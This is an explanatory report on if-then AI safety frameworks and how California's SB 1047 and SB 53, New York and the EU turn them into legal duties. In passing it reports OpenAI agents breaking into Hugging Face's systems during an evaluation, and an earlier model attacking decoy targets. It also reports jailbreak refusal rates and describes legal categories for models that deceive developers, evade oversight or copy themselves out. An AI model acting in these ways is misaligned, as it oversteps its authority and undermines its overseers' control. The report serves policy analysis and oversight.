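# If-then safety frameworks in law: California, New York and the EU

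## What is an if-then safety framework, and what can a law do with one?

An if-then safety framework is a written policy in which an AI developer promises that if a model reaches a given dangerous capability, the developer will hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. The capability might be guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published the first such policies in 2023 and 2024 as voluntary promises.

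Legislators and regulators have since tried to turn the promises into legal duties. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a successor, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The state rewrote it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security, dates from July 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules behind it since August 2026. The two states' laws use the name "frontier AI framework" for the developer's policy, and the EU Code uses "Safety and Security Framework" for the same kind of document.

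### One threshold, from test to safeguard

OpenAI's if-then framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High as ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as ability that could open unprecedented new ones. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time, because of the danger of cyberattack. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a fairly full account of the decision.

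A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires action. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

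No single test settles whether a model can do that. OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must write attacks for publicly known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI built a new set from 20 severe, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened an HTML file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold only after considering all these results together.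 A few weeks earlier, it had said only that it could not rule out critical capabilities.

The safeguards had to cover two dangers: a malicious user using Astra to attack someone's systems, and the model acting without authority. To address the first, OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, ran separate classifiers over its traffic to catch what the refusals missed, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In the company's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The second danger had already occurred with other OpenAI agents, which broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI built decoy targets modelled on that episode. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards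 off, went after them in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task midway.

The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it did this work. The "if" therefore had a visible consequence, which matters for a voluntary policy. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, and judged that the remaining risk was low enough. It can also change the terms, and was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

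### Where the idea came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first company policy, with that title, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The three policies differed from the start in how strictly the "if" determined the "then". Anthropic graded its safeguards in "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and committed to pausing deployment and development as needed to meet them. OpenAI scored each model's risk with safeguards in place, and ruled out release above "medium" and further development above "high". Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards, but left the choice of safeguards for each level to case-by-case decisions.

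In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, eleven companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic did. That makes twelve in all, fewer than the sixteen that signed in Seoul.

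Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped to develop the idea in 2023 and made the fullest public case for it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published in September 2024. His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He calls that ability a tripwire, meaning a capability threshold that the developer sets in advance and must act on once a model crosses it. The developer may then release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that can do neither should not release or even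 store such a model, which Karnofsky says probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. When he returned to the subject that December, Karnofsky (2024) defined the commitment as safeguards at a given capability and, if needed, a delay until they are ready.

Karnofsky's main argument for the approach is that people who disagree about the danger can sign the same commitment. Some think that models with such abilities could arrive any day, and others think they will take decades or never come. The first group expects the commitment to bring strong safeguards soon, while the second expects it to require little more than a round of tests. They only have to agree that a certain situation would call for certain measures if it arose. He also saw other benefits: testers have a definite question to answer, companies can plan security hiring around a date, and voluntary policies serve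 as prototypes for rules that a regulator might later enforce. Some people now conclude from the same reasoning that conditional limits are the kind of binding limits that legislatures will accept.

The compromise is real, but it postpones part of the disagreement. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive may also disagree about whether it has arrived. Doubters would then have to take burdensome steps that they readily promised when the danger seemed remote, so a good deal depends on who interprets the test results.

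### Who the law covers, and what sets off its duties

Public debate about these laws often confuses two kinds of threshold. One is the compute threshold, the amount of computation used in training that decides whether a law covers a developer or model at all. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff that Kodama and Chen (2026) wrote for METR, gives the figures. California's SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A developer above that threshold that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The EU's AI Act covers a model at a tenth of that computation, 10^25 operations, unless the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, grants a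 waiver.

None of these numbers measures what a model can do. California's stricter tier covers a company with $600 million in revenue and a very large model, even if that model turns out to be useless to a weapon-maker. A small laboratory that trained a dangerous model with a hundredth of the computation would fall outside the law. Legislators accept this crudeness because a developer can estimate its computation before training starts and its revenue is in its accounts, so everyone knows early on who has to comply.

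Unlike the compute threshold, a capability threshold is part of the developer's framework and determines what a developer that is already covered must do about a particular model. (The equivalent in the EU Code is a "systemic risk tier".) Large models can exceed the compute threshold for years without reaching any capability threshold, and during that time the law may require only paperwork and testing.

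Capability thresholds are also much harder to measure than a count of operations. For the weapons tripwire, Karnofsky describes the ideal experiment: give determined amateurs a model, basic equipment and some money, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless stand-in or, most often, written questions on biology and chemistry. A model may look weak on these tests because the testers prompted it badly, or strong because it had memorised similar problems. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest the model is close to having the ability.

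Anthropic's threshold for automated research leaves much to judgement. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because research has been automated. "Dramatically" means at least double the usual pace. If better algorithms and more computation together normally multiply the effective scale of training by nine in a year, the threshold would require a multiple of about 81, or two years' growth in one. Anthropic has revised this definition twice in 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

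Outsiders have also found it hard to judge whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds. METR reviewed the company's August assessment with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 9 November, four days after the review, Anthropic published a safety document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that the model had not met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic stated in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can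 be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A law that bases a duty on such a threshold has to specify whose assessment counts.

### Four duties, from weakest to strongest

A legislature can attach four kinds of duty to if-then frameworks. The duties differ in how much they let the developer decide.

A **disclosure duty** requires a developer to publish or report something, such as its framework or a test result. SB 53, for example, requires every large frontier developer to post its framework on its website. Readers can then compare companies and notice when one drops a promise, but a company can satisfy the duty with a weak framework as long as it covers the required topics.

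A **compliance duty** obliges a developer to do what its own published framework says. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation if it fails to follow its framework. If a company's framework says it will hold back a model above some threshold, the state can fine it for breaking that promise, even though the state never set the threshold. The weakness is that companies write their own frameworks, and some have loosened their promises since 2023. The document that the law enforces is also not always the company's best-known policy. Anthropic, for example, deals with the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, outside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

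With a **substantive standard**, the law or a regulator sets the required level of safety rather than leaving it to the developer. Kodama and Chen give the example of the EU Code, which requires a company that signs it to protect its models at least against outside attackers who do not work for a state and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The company may aim higher and may choose its methods.

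A **conditional halt** is a duty not to develop, release or use a model while a stated condition holds, such as an unacceptable risk. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in a post in late November 2026. Regulators who found a model's risks unacceptable could block its commercial release, and even its training or use inside the company. In the same post he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safeguards, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic chose that delay and could end it when it liked, but under Amodei's proposal a regulator would decide, and the company would have to wait even if it disagreed about the risk.

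## What would SB 1047 have required, and why did California's governor veto it?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), contained all four kinds of duty. It would have required a developer to publish a safety plan, follow it, and meet a standard of care that the developer did not write. It would also have prohibited the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster.

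### Which models and which harms

The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, that meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 later adopted, at a cost above $100 million. Developers were to estimate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A company also counted as a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million.

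From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation counts every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. Because computing tends to get cheaper, increasingly capable models could have fallen below the dollar amounts over time. If one company spent $120 million training a model and a rival trained an equally capable one for $60 million two years later, the bill's duties would have applied only to the first company.

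The bill aimed at "critical harm", which it defined by severity and by route:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or the same damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
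- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed.

### What a developer had to do

Most of the duties took effect before training began. A developer first had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by skilled, well-funded attackers who could persist for months. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. In planning a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether switching the model off would disrupt critical infrastructure.

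The developer would also have had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's counterpart to an if-then framework. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model, or versions that others might make from it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to describe the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The bill did not call for capability thresholds by name, so a company could have written a protocol without one like OpenAI's for cyberattack. But the protocol's requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them.

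The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and give the Attorney General the full version on request. It would also have had to implement the protocol "as written", put senior staff in charge of compliance, and review the protocol every year.

Before using the model for real work or releasing it, the developer would also have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that actions by the model could be traced to it.

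From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The bill required the audit report to identify any breaches and assess the company's internal controls, and the developer to publish a redacted copy. It also required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General, which had to assess the risk that the protocol would fail even if followed. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights or a model acting on its own in a way that made critical harm more likely. The bill would also have protected employees who told the state about dangers, including dangers from models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

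### The clause that forbade release

The conditional halt was in section 22603(c), which would have barred a developer from using a covered model, or making it available to the public or to customers, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause exempted use exclusively for training the model, reasonably evaluating it, or complying with the law.

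Under those exemptions, a developer could have kept training and testing a model that worried it. On a plain reading, the developer could not have used that model inside the company for work unrelated to training or evaluating it, such as writing software for a different product. The clause therefore covered internal use as well as public release.

SB 1047's standard of unreasonable risk came from outside the company. Suppose a developer sets its biological threshold at guiding a complete novice through every step of making a weapon. Its new model greatly helps a trained biologist but takes a novice only part of the way, so the company's own framework permits release. If the law only required the developer to follow its framework, the state would have no grounds to object. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could still have argued that the risk was unreasonable, and a court would have decided.

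The bill did not define "unreasonable risk", but it listed what a court should weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a company could have fully followed a weak protocol and still lost. The comparison with other companies would have pushed developers with weaker protocols to improve, but if every protocol in the industry had been weak, a weak one would have looked normal.

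Developers would still have been the first to judge whether a model was safe, because nobody had to approve it before release. The state could have sued afterwards if it disagreed. Developers would have had to follow a legal standard that no court had yet applied to AI, and the state would have had to learn of the danger in time from the audit, the signed statement, an incident report or an employee.

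### Who would have enforced it

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop or comply, over any violation. The state could have used injunctions to enforce the ban on release, or to make a company follow a neglected protocol, even if no one had been hurt and no threat was imminent. It could have sought civil penalties, on a scale tied to the cost of training the model, only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. After harm, it could also have recovered damages, including punitive damages.

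The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company subject to the board's regulation. The board would have been responsible for approving the Government Operations Agency's rules on compute thresholds and audits, and its yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Developers would have had to consider that guidance but would not have been obliged to follow it. The board would have had no power to license or block models.

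### The August amendments and the votes

The final text was milder in several ways than the version that reached the Assembly. Wiener amended the bill substantially on 15 August 2024 in response to advice from industry (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). Tech Policy Press lists the main concessions. The official summaries of successive versions on CalMatters' tracker page, *SB 1047* (2024), show that some changes made the bill stricter.

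| | Before the August amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| State body | A Frontier Model Division to review developers' certificates, publish summaries and charge fees | No division; developers report to the Attorney General |
| Yearly declaration | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, without the perjury penalty |
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
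| Penalties before harm | Wider power for the Attorney General to seek them | Against developers, only for an imminent threat to public safety |
| Ban on use | Commercial or public use | Any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance |
| Risk that triggers the ban | That the model "can" cause critical harm | That the model "will" cause it |
| First yearly audit | 2028 | 2026 |

The change from "assurance" to "care" shifted the focus from the result to the developer's conduct. Reasonable assurance suggests that a company can vouch for its model's safety. Reasonable care is the test in negligence cases, where a court asks whether the defendant took the precautions a sensible person in its position would have taken.

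Replacing "can" with "will" drew less attention than the end of the Frontier Model Division, but it may have mattered as much. Almost any very capable model can help with something terrible once someone strips out its safeguards, so a ban based on what a model can do might have covered models that were well protected. The final wording, like an if-then framework, focused on how likely harm was with the safeguards in place.

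The amendments made the bill stricter on internal use and audits. A ban that had covered commercial and public use now covered nearly everything except training and testing, and audits were to begin two years earlier. Tech Policy Press also lists a concession to small companies, a new fine-tuning threshold that would let start-ups adapt open models without taking on a developer's duties. The final text set that threshold at $10 million.

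The Senate passed the original version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists the members by name. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the count as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Thirteen of the 77 members who had answered the roll that morning did not vote on the bill. The Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9.

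The legislature did not override the veto. An override in California takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. When the bill passed, it had enough votes for an override in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

### The veto message, tested against the bill

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his letter to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on model size. He described the key question as whether to regulate models according to their cost and computation or their "actual risks", and argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, or more so.

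He was right that a compute threshold leaves this gap, and the $100 million floor would have kept the agency from closing it later. But he overlooked that the bill used computation and cost to decide which developers had to test their models and take precautions. Whether a developer could then release a particular model depended on the risk of critical harm, which is very close to the "actual risks" that Newsom wanted to measure. The bill also reached some small specialised models indirectly, because the developer of a covered model had to plan for what others might turn it into. If Newsom was worried that the bill missed dangerous small models, the natural remedy was to extend it to them, but he did not propose that in his veto message.

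Newsom also argued from the same premise that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He offered no evidence that people would have reacted this way, and the objection applies to any law that deals with part of a problem. In the same letter he took credit for signing over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Bustamante reports that these were mainly about deepfakes and digital likenesses, so they also left most of the dangers of AI unaddressed. The objection would have more weight if the bill's supporters had presented it as a complete answer, or if passing it had made a broader law less likely.

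The governor objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. As a result, he wrote, it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is partly true. If a model was large enough, its developer would have needed a protocol, an audit and a signed statement even if the model only summarised emails. For the harms in the bill, though, the setting is a poor guide to the danger. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent can do so in an ordinary chat window, outside any high-risk setting. Rules based on the setting are better suited to other problems, such as a biased system that screens job applicants. The strictest part of the bill, the ban on use and release, also applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

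Newsom also objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The second objection is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which required the agency to update the compute thresholds every year to reflect technical developments and the scientific literature, and developers to review their protocols and safeguards every year. The state's guidance also had to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body whose evidence-based work Newsom cited as a model in the same letter.

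The first half is stronger. In four short paragraphs of findings, the legislature states that AI "may" have the potential to create new threats, but it doesn't analyze how soon or by what route. The bill doesn't explain why it draws the line at 10^26 operations or at $100 million.

### Did Newsom object to conditional limits?

Most of Newsom's veto message concerns which models the law should cover and what evidence it should rest on. He did not mention the ban on use or release, the shutdown requirement or the audits, and he named the Board of Frontier Models only to describe the bill. He agreed with Wiener on the general principle, writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "Safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also accepted that California might have to act without Congress, provided it relied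 on evidence and science. This set him apart from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California who welcomed the veto because, Bustamante reports, she thought the federal government should handle the issue.

Newsom's silence on the ban is weak evidence that he would have accepted it in a better-drafted bill, since he rejected the bill for its scope and had no need to give his opinion of its remedies. His demand for an analysis of AI's trajectory also fits poorly with Karnofsky's case for conditional limits, whose main advantage is that nobody has to agree on a forecast first. Newsom may only have meant that the thresholds should come from research. But he also wrote approvingly of laws against "specific, known risks" and of guarding against "demonstrable" ones, and a stricter reading of that standard would count against any limit on a danger that has not yet appeared.

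There are also reasons to doubt that the argument about size decided the matter. The governor opens his letter by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warns more than once about holding back innovation. AI companies and several members of Congress from his own party had opposed the bill. Bustamante reports a reason that is not in the letter, which is that it was unclear how the bill would apply and what its consequences would be.

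Newsom's later conduct is the best evidence that drawing the line by size was not a fatal flaw in SB 1047. A year after the veto, and after advice from an expert group he had set up, he signed SB 53, which starts from the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties depend on a company's revenue, which is an even weaker indicator of a model's danger than the cost of training.

The two decisions can still be reconciled without assuming that Newsom was insincere. A crude size threshold does little harm if developers above it must publish a document and follow it, but far more if they must keep a model off the market under a standard that a court will apply afterwards. On that reading, Newsom sincerely objected to the size threshold, but his objection was decisive only in combination with the strength of SB 1047's duties, which his letter hardly discussed.

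## What does California's SB 53 require?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow an if-then framework, but lets them decide what to commit to in it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener based much of the new bill on a report by Newsom's expert group.

### The Working Group's advice

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. The report did not endorse any particular bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a hearing on 16 July, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the report at length and compares the bill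 with it.

The Working Group thought compute thresholds, if lawmakers used them at all, worked best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen for entities" that might need closer scrutiny. It wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. It cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models, while a size test could catch large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

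The group cited the companies' own statements about capability thresholds. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. The group concluded that the industry already judged danger by such thresholds, and that outside experts could check a developer's claims if they knew the thresholds.

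The group wanted developers to disclose the risks of their models, the safeguards against them, and how the two relate. It cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as a warning. But developers can disclose only what they know, so the group also called for assessments by outsiders, who are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff and have no commercial tie to it. Some commenters on the draft doubted that there were enough qualified evaluators and noted that the field had no settled standards.

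The final law follows the group's advice on transparency and incident reports, and part of its advice on whistleblowers. It goes against the advice on company size, because its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue. It is also harder to update than the group wanted. A July draft would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered, but under the final text, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes every year and the legislature decides whether to make them.

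### What a framework must describe

The central provision is section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice;
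2. defining thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations (safeguards that reduce the risk) based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
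6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs fresh disclosures;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that these processes happen;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

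The second, third and fourth matters make up the if-then part. A developer worried about biological weapons, for example, explains under the second what level of help to a weapon-maker would count as dangerous and how it tests for it. Under the third, it explains which safeguards follow from the test results. Under the fourth, it explains how it reviews the results and the safeguards before it launches the model or its own staff start using it heavily.

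The section requires only descriptions. It doesn't set the threshold, specify how strong the safeguards must be, or dictate what the developer should decide after its review. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a second hearing on 11 September, explains that developers only have to disclose "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that uses no outside testers could satisfy the fifth requirement by disclosing that it uses none.

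The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the framework has to cover. It includes only foreseeable and material risks that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

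The wording on cyberattacks is narrower than in July, when the bill covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" one. Under the final cyberattack wording, if a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would not count as a catastrophic risk, however much damage it did. A developer may well set a threshold for this kind of misuse, as OpenAI has, but the law doesn't appear to require its framework to address it.

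### The force of "comply with"

Without the words "comply with", the section would mostly be a disclosure duty. With them, it is also a compliance duty.

A company's duty to follow its own framework matters more when the framework is specific. Suppose a company promises not to release any model above its cyber threshold until outside experts have failed to break its safeguards, and then releases one without asking the experts. The Attorney General can sue over the broken promise. If the company had written only that it would "consider appropriate additional safeguards" for such a model, it would be hard to show that it had broken its framework, whatever it released. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

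The phrase "comply with" was a late addition, in the text by 5 September. The July text required a developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its policy. "Implement" arguably already required the company to act on its policy, but a company could have argued that setting up the right procedures was enough, even if it departed from them in a particular case. That argument is much harder to make under "comply with". The September text also included a penalty for a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

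This change is easy to miss. The official digest at the head of the act, in the copy posted by the law firm Sidley, still describes a duty to write, implement and publish a framework, and doesn't mention compliance. The legislature's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, state an intent "to create more transparency" and say safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". The section itself is clear, and neither the digest nor the findings create an exception to it, though a company accused of breaking its framework might cite both to argue for a lenient reading.

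In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that a company should be able to replace a safeguard in its published protocol if a better one became available. The final law addresses this by letting developers change their frameworks, as long as they publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

### What developers must report

The law also requires several kinds of report. A developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller companies, this short document gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and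 other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in the "system card" that companies usually publish with a new model.

The developer can publish the report on the same day as it releases the model, so outsiders can use the report to criticise the release but are not guaranteed a chance to object beforehand.

Developers don't need a transparency report for models they use only internally, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. But large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. The public doesn't see them, because the next section of the code, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts them from the California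 Public Records Act, along with incident reports and employees' reports.

All developers above the compute threshold, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The September committee analysis lists four kinds of incident:

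- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

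Most of these definitions apply only after someone has been hurt. If thieves stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would not be a critical safety incident under the first definition. It would have been one under the July text, and SB 1047 would have required the company to report it within 72 hours. Requiring an injury is odd in this case, because the state could help most before the thieves used the model.

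Members of the public may also report incidents, following the Working Group's suggestion that reporting be mandatory for developers and voluntary for everyone else. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. From 1 January 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks, so a company that broke its framework while claiming to follow it could be liable for both the breach and the false claim. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

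Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years.

### Whistleblowers and enforcement

The Working Group had noticed that most existing whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law. An employee who revealed that a company had released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have had no protection, because breaking a company policy was usually legal. SB 53 narrows this gap in two ways. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires large frontier developers to comply with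 their own frameworks, so employees can report a breach of the framework as a violation of the law.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large frontier developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the status of their reports. Other staff rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation.

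Sources disagree on whether SB 53 protects contractors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a summary by a policy think tank, lists them as protected. According to the September committee analysis, late amendments removed them, which leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected. The committee's account is probably more accurate because it directly describes the amended text.

The Attorney General enforces the main duties by suing for civil penalties. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for this work, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That estimate appears to date from when the department was also going to receive the incident reports, a job later given to the Office of Emergency Services.

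### What changed between July and September

On 16 July 2025 Wiener accepted committee amendments that would have made the bill more like a law about tripwires. In September the committee listed the ways in which he had since narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The most important differences are these:

| | After the July amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in the framework | The thresholds, how the developer tests for them, and what it will do if a model reaches each one | How the developer approaches defining and assessing thresholds and applying mitigations |
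| Report at release | Whether the model has reached a threshold, and what the developer did about it | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| First time a model reaches a threshold | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days | No separate report |
| Developer's own policy | Must "implement" it | Must "implement" and "comply with" it |
| Assessments of internal use | Published on the company's website | Confidential summaries to the state |
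| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |

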